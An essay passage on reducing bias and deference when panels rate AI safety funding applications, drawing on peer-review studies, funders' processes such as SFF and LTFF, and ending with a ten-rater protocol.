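Teplitskiy and colleagues studied reviews of 7,981 neuroscience papers submitted to the journal PLOS ONE, which asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid. They used co-authorship to measure how close each reviewer was to a paper's authors. A reviewer who had written a paper with one of them was one step away, and a co-author's co-author was two. On a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept), scores rose by about 0.11 points with each step closer.

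Teplitskiy and colleagues think the main cause of this pattern is schools of thought, groups of researchers who share views on disputed questions of method. Favours between friends can't easily explain the whole pattern, because reviewers two steps away gave higher scores than those three or more steps away, although neither group had much to gain from pleasing the author. The researchers couldn't tell whether close reviewers were too generous or distant ones too harsh. Authors had also suggested more than half of the co-authors who reviewed their papers, and may have picked people they expected to like that particular paper.

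If the same thing happens in AI safety, excluding the friends of Tern's founder would not be enough. A rater who has never met the founder may still share the founder's belief that hidden abilities are the most dangerous property of AI models. Closeness can also lower a project's score. In *Tough Crowd*, Krisch describes a study in which the harshest reviews often came from the people who knew the field best. So a donor can't correct for closeness by subtracting a fixed amount from every friend's score.

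The best mix of close and distant raters depends on the size of the panel. Suppose close raters all overrate projects of their own kind by half a point, and each also makes a random error of about 1 point. Distant raters don't have this bias, but their random errors are about 2 points.

| Number of raters | Average squared error, close raters | Average squared error, distant raters |
|---|---|---|
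| 1 | 1.25 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

With fewer than 12 raters, the donor does better with close raters. With more than 12, distant raters are better because their random errors cancel out, while the close raters' shared bias remains. But this assumes that distant raters make independent errors. Someone who knows little about Tern has more reason to rely on its founder's famous former employer, and ten such raters will all make the same mistake if that employer is a poor guide. Excluding everyone who knows the work could therefore make ratings depend more on prestige.

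### What a donor can hide

Hiding names stops raters from using prestige cues, but it works better for a finished paper than for an organisation. Describing Tern as "a group of six that tests whether AI models hide their abilities" would identify it to most people in the field, and a vaguer description would leave raters with little to judge.

Hiding names helps less when raters can still recognise the organisation. If a famous name adds 1 point and 70% of raters recognise the organisation without its name, the average bonus falls only to 0.7 points. Even for papers, Teplitskiy and colleagues note that earlier comparisons of reviews with and without names had, surprisingly, not consistently found even small differences, although a later comparison using the Nobel laureate's paper found a very large one.

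A donor can instead hide the names on a sample of an organisation's work, such as one report, a set of test results or a two-page research plan. A helper removes the authors' names, the acknowledgements and phrases like "in our previous work". Raters score the sample first, then learn whose it is and score the organisation.

Suppose Ben gives Tern's report a 5 with the names removed, then sees the founder's CV and gives the organisation an 8. The 8 may be sensible, but the donor can tell that it depends heavily on the CV. The donor already has that CV and can decide how much weight to give it without counting it again for each rater.

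After scoring a sample, each rater should guess who wrote it. If raters who guess correctly score famous teams higher than other raters do, the names may still be affecting the scores. The donor shouldn't simply discard the scores of raters who guess correctly, though, because they often know the subject best.

New organisations may have no work to sample. The donor could ask every applicant to do the same short task, such as criticising a published test of an AI model, and pay them for their time. This would show how well the founders reason about a technical problem, but not whether they can run an organisation.

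### Scoring one criterion at a time

A rater who scores Tern's research, then its management, then its openness has the same impression of Tern in mind throughout. To weaken this halo effect, the rater can score every organisation's research before scoring any organisation's management. The rater then compares organisations on one question at a time. The lecturer experiment shows why a remedy is needed, but it didn't test this one, and a rater who admires Tern will still admire it when scoring its management.

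The extra work is considerable. With 12 projects and four criteria, a rater opens a file 48 times instead of 12. If it takes five minutes to get back into a file each time, the 36 extra openings add three hours.

An easier option is to let raters leave a score blank. The form can ask for one piece of evidence with each score and tell raters to skip any criterion for which they have none. Anna would then have left Tern's management score blank. But most of the remaining management scores may come from Tern's friends and former staff, so the donor needs to know who gave them.

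A stricter version assigns each criterion to different raters. Someone who sees only Tern's budget, staff turnover and project deadlines can't be swayed by its research, but they may still have heard of the founder. The donor also needs more raters to get the same number of scores on each criterion.

### Scores before discussion

Recording a score before hearing anyone else's protects each rater's own judgment from deference and information cascades. There is some support for this in the machine-learning conference trial, where reviewers scored papers in advance and the order in which they spoke had no detectable effect on decisions. However, the trial had no comparison group of reviewers who hadn't scored in advance.

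The donor should keep these first scores even if raters later change them. Li describes how up to three NIH reviewers scored an application before the meeting, then presented their opinions to a committee whose members all voted. The NIH destroyed the initial scores and each member's vote after the meeting, so nobody could check how far the first reviewers had influenced the rest. PLOS ONE kept its records of each round of review. Its reviewers could see one another's decisions after the first round, so Teplitskiy and colleagues measured agreement separately for each round to avoid mistaking influence for independent agreement.

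Discussion is still useful, because one rater may have found an error that the others missed. The form can let raters revise their scores if they write down why. A reason such as "The report tested only 20 cases" gives others something to check. If the reason is only that "Two people I respect rated it highly", the donor should use the first score, because that is not a new fact about the project.

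### Who should know a rater's name

Anonymity helps when raters hide a low opinion of Tern for fear of offending a possible employer, but not when they sincerely defer, as Chloe did.

Raters can be anonymous to the public, the organisations, other raters or the donor, and each kind of anonymity has different effects. Hiding raters' names from each other during the discussion makes it harder for them to defer to the most famous member of the panel. Hiding their names from the organisations protects them from retaliation. But the donor needs to know who gave each score, or a founder's close friend could praise the project without anyone noticing the connection.

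In a small field, raters can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed. If only one panel member has worked at Tern, a comment about its staff meetings will reveal who wrote it. The donor can promise to publish only averages and to paraphrase comments, but the criticism organisations receive will then be less specific.

### Asking where a rating came from

Knowing a rater's hours spent, sources and conflicts of interest helps the donor interpret a rating, though it doesn't make the rating more independent. A score based on six hours of reading is usually more informative than one based on ten minutes. But raters with long experience also tend to have personal ties, so hours shouldn't automatically decide how much a score counts.

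Conflict-of-interest questions should be factual. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's study didn't know what had influenced them, so it is better to ask "Have you applied for a job there, shared a grant with its staff or written a paper with them in the past five years?" than "Can you judge this project fairly?" Raters should also state on the form which approaches to AI safety they consider most promising, since schools of thought can matter as much as personal ties.

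Clarke proposed that people who give a date for extremely capable AI should also say whom they are deferring to, and how. In one of his model answers, someone has put their own numbers into an existing forecasting method after 30 minutes' thought, but hasn't studied the method enough to know whether they accept its assumptions. In another, the person admits to having no independent view and not knowing whom to trust. He also suggested asking other people how they reached their views.

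A commenter on Clarke's post gave an example of what such questions can uncover. In 2018, more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI would soon reach a certain level of ability. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter questioned a couple of them further and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind. He turned out to be right about a year later, but anyone who had counted a dozen independent opinions would have been far too confident in the claim beforehand.

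Another commenter objected that people often don't realise they are deferring. Someone who hears that AI is some number of years away for various technical reasons may think the reasons convinced them, when they really trusted the speaker. The commenter called such technical evidence "nearly always disguised testimonial evidence", partly because the speaker may have left out the counterarguments. One of the organisers of the timelines survey disagreed that accepting a good argument counts as deference. They thought a person could learn an argument from someone else, find it convincing and still have an independent impression.

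When a rater repeats someone else's argument, it adds evidence only if the rater tested it and would have rejected a bad one. So the rating form should have raters list their reasons and say which ones they have checked and how.

*Tools for deferring gracefully* lists signs of deference that raters can look for in themselves, such as associating an idea with a particular person, struggling to recall the arguments for it, or feeling nervous about saying the opposite. The post also recommends saying where a piece of information came from when passing it on, so that listeners don't count it twice if they hear it again from someone else, and can discard it if they know the original source was wrong. A rater who defers to someone should also say what would make them stop trusting that person, such as an obvious error in the person's main argument.

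The post's most useful suggestion for a donor is that raters report the opinion they had before taking other people's views into account. Chloe would write "4 from my own reading, because of the small number of tests; 8 after a well-known researcher's praise". The donor would then get her final judgment as well as her initial rating and the reason for it, which an 8 alone would leave out.

Raters will be reluctant to admit deference if doing so makes them look lazy. The commenter who traced a claim to Hassabis had also spent a year asking people whom they deferred to on timelines, and usually got no answer. *Tools for deferring gracefully* argues that openly deferring is respectable because nobody can investigate everything. A donor can act on this by paying raters the same and inviting them back whether or not they defer.

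One commenter warned of the opposite problem, "anti-deference", in which AI safety researchers dismiss a view because it comes from a well-known sceptic such as Gary Marcus. A rater might likewise mark down a project because of who praised it. A list of trusted sources won't reveal this, so the form can ask whose opinions lowered the score as well as whose raised it.

### Who sees whose scores at AI safety funders

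The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant recommendations for Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Its evaluators, called recommenders, work with funders in a shared app over a series of meetings. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve recommenders specified how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation, then adjusted these figures as they talked to one another. Tallinn separately set how far he would defer to each recommender. The announcement does not state whether recommenders could see one another's figures before entering their own.

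The recommenders worked in three groups, called tracks, and support from one track could be enough for an organisation to receive money. AI Safety Camp got all of its $200,000 from the three recommenders on the Freedom Track, which focuses on preventing AI from concentrating power. The same track recommended $1.56 million for MIRI, while the six people on the Main Track recommended $46,000. Only about a tenth of the round's $34 million came from a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's views. This system helps unusual projects without a good reputation across the field, but it can also fund a project that one group wrongly admires. The gaps between tracks don't measure disagreement alone, because another dollar may do less good once someone else has funded the organisation.

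Three of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve recommenders stayed anonymous to the public. The announcement lists totals for each track but not for each person, which also gives the named recommenders some protection. The fund changes its recommenders every round, and for 2026 it publicly invited suggestions for candidates and for networks to search. Both practices could bring in raters who make different errors.

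Reputation may still matter before the recommenders start. To be sure of consideration, an applicant must first get a "speculation grant" from a trusted person chosen by Tallinn or an adviser. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one, so recommenders learn little from whether an applicant has a grant. But the amounts in 2025 ranged from about $10,000 to over $500,000, and the amount could influence recommenders who see it before they form an opinion, as an earlier score would.

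The Long-Term Future Fund, which also supports AI safety work, gives one manager the main responsibility for each application. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* explains that this manager scores the application from −5 to +5 and that other managers may score it afterwards. The fund approves the grant if the average score is above a threshold, which was 2.9 when it published the post. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes a similar system in which the other managers read the first manager's written assessment before they score.

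| Funder | Who scores first | What later raters know | How scores become a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Up to three reviewers | The first reviewers' opinions | Average of anonymous votes, then the budget sets a cut-off |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Recommenders enter figures for each application | Colleagues' views, through discussion | Tallinn decides how far to defer to each recommender |
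| Long-Term Future Fund | One manager | Not specified in the post | Average compared with a threshold |
| ARM Fund | One manager | The first manager's written assessment | Average compared with a threshold |

Reading the first assessment saves time and lets later managers check its reasoning, but also exposes them to its conclusion. Suppose the first manager gives a project 4 and two others, working alone, would each give it 2. The average is 2.7, below a threshold of 2.9. If reading the assessment moves each of them halfway towards the first manager's score, they both write 3, the average rises to 3.3 and the project gets its grant. The managers could avoid this by scoring the application alone first, then reading the assessment and scoring again. That would take a few more minutes per application.

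Coefficient Giving usually finds projects to fund through its staff's own research, so the person who discovers one may also be the first to rate it. Before treating one of its grants as independent support for a project, a donor could ask whether anyone there had scored the project without first reading a colleague's recommendation.

### A protocol for ten raters

Suppose a donor wants to rate 12 projects. The steps below would take ten raters about 12 hours each, or 120 hours in total. At $100 an hour that costs $12,000, which is reasonable for someone giving away $2 million but too much for someone giving $100,000. The smaller donor could use three raters and skip the unnamed samples.

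1. Choose four raters who know this kind of work well, three from other parts of AI safety and three from neighbouring fields such as software testing or public policy. Take no more than two from any one employer or mentor.
2. Send a sample of each project's work without names. Raters score it and guess who produced it.
3. Reveal the names and ask for scores on each criterion across all 12 projects before moving to the next. Raters give a piece of evidence for each score and leave it blank if they have none.
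4. On the same form, ask for hours spent, reasons checked, people whose opinions raised or lowered the score, jobs or grants that could create a conflict, and the score the rater would give without anyone else's opinion. Raters can also predict the panel's average, which makes it possible to correct for shared information later.
5. Lock the scores, then circulate the reasons without names or numbers and hold a discussion. Raters may change a score if they write down the fact or argument that changed it.
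6. Sort the projects into those to fund, those to reject and those to investigate further, instead of ranking them from 1 to 12. Boudreau found that peer review is more reliable at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work, so the donor should spend any remaining time on the projects in the middle.
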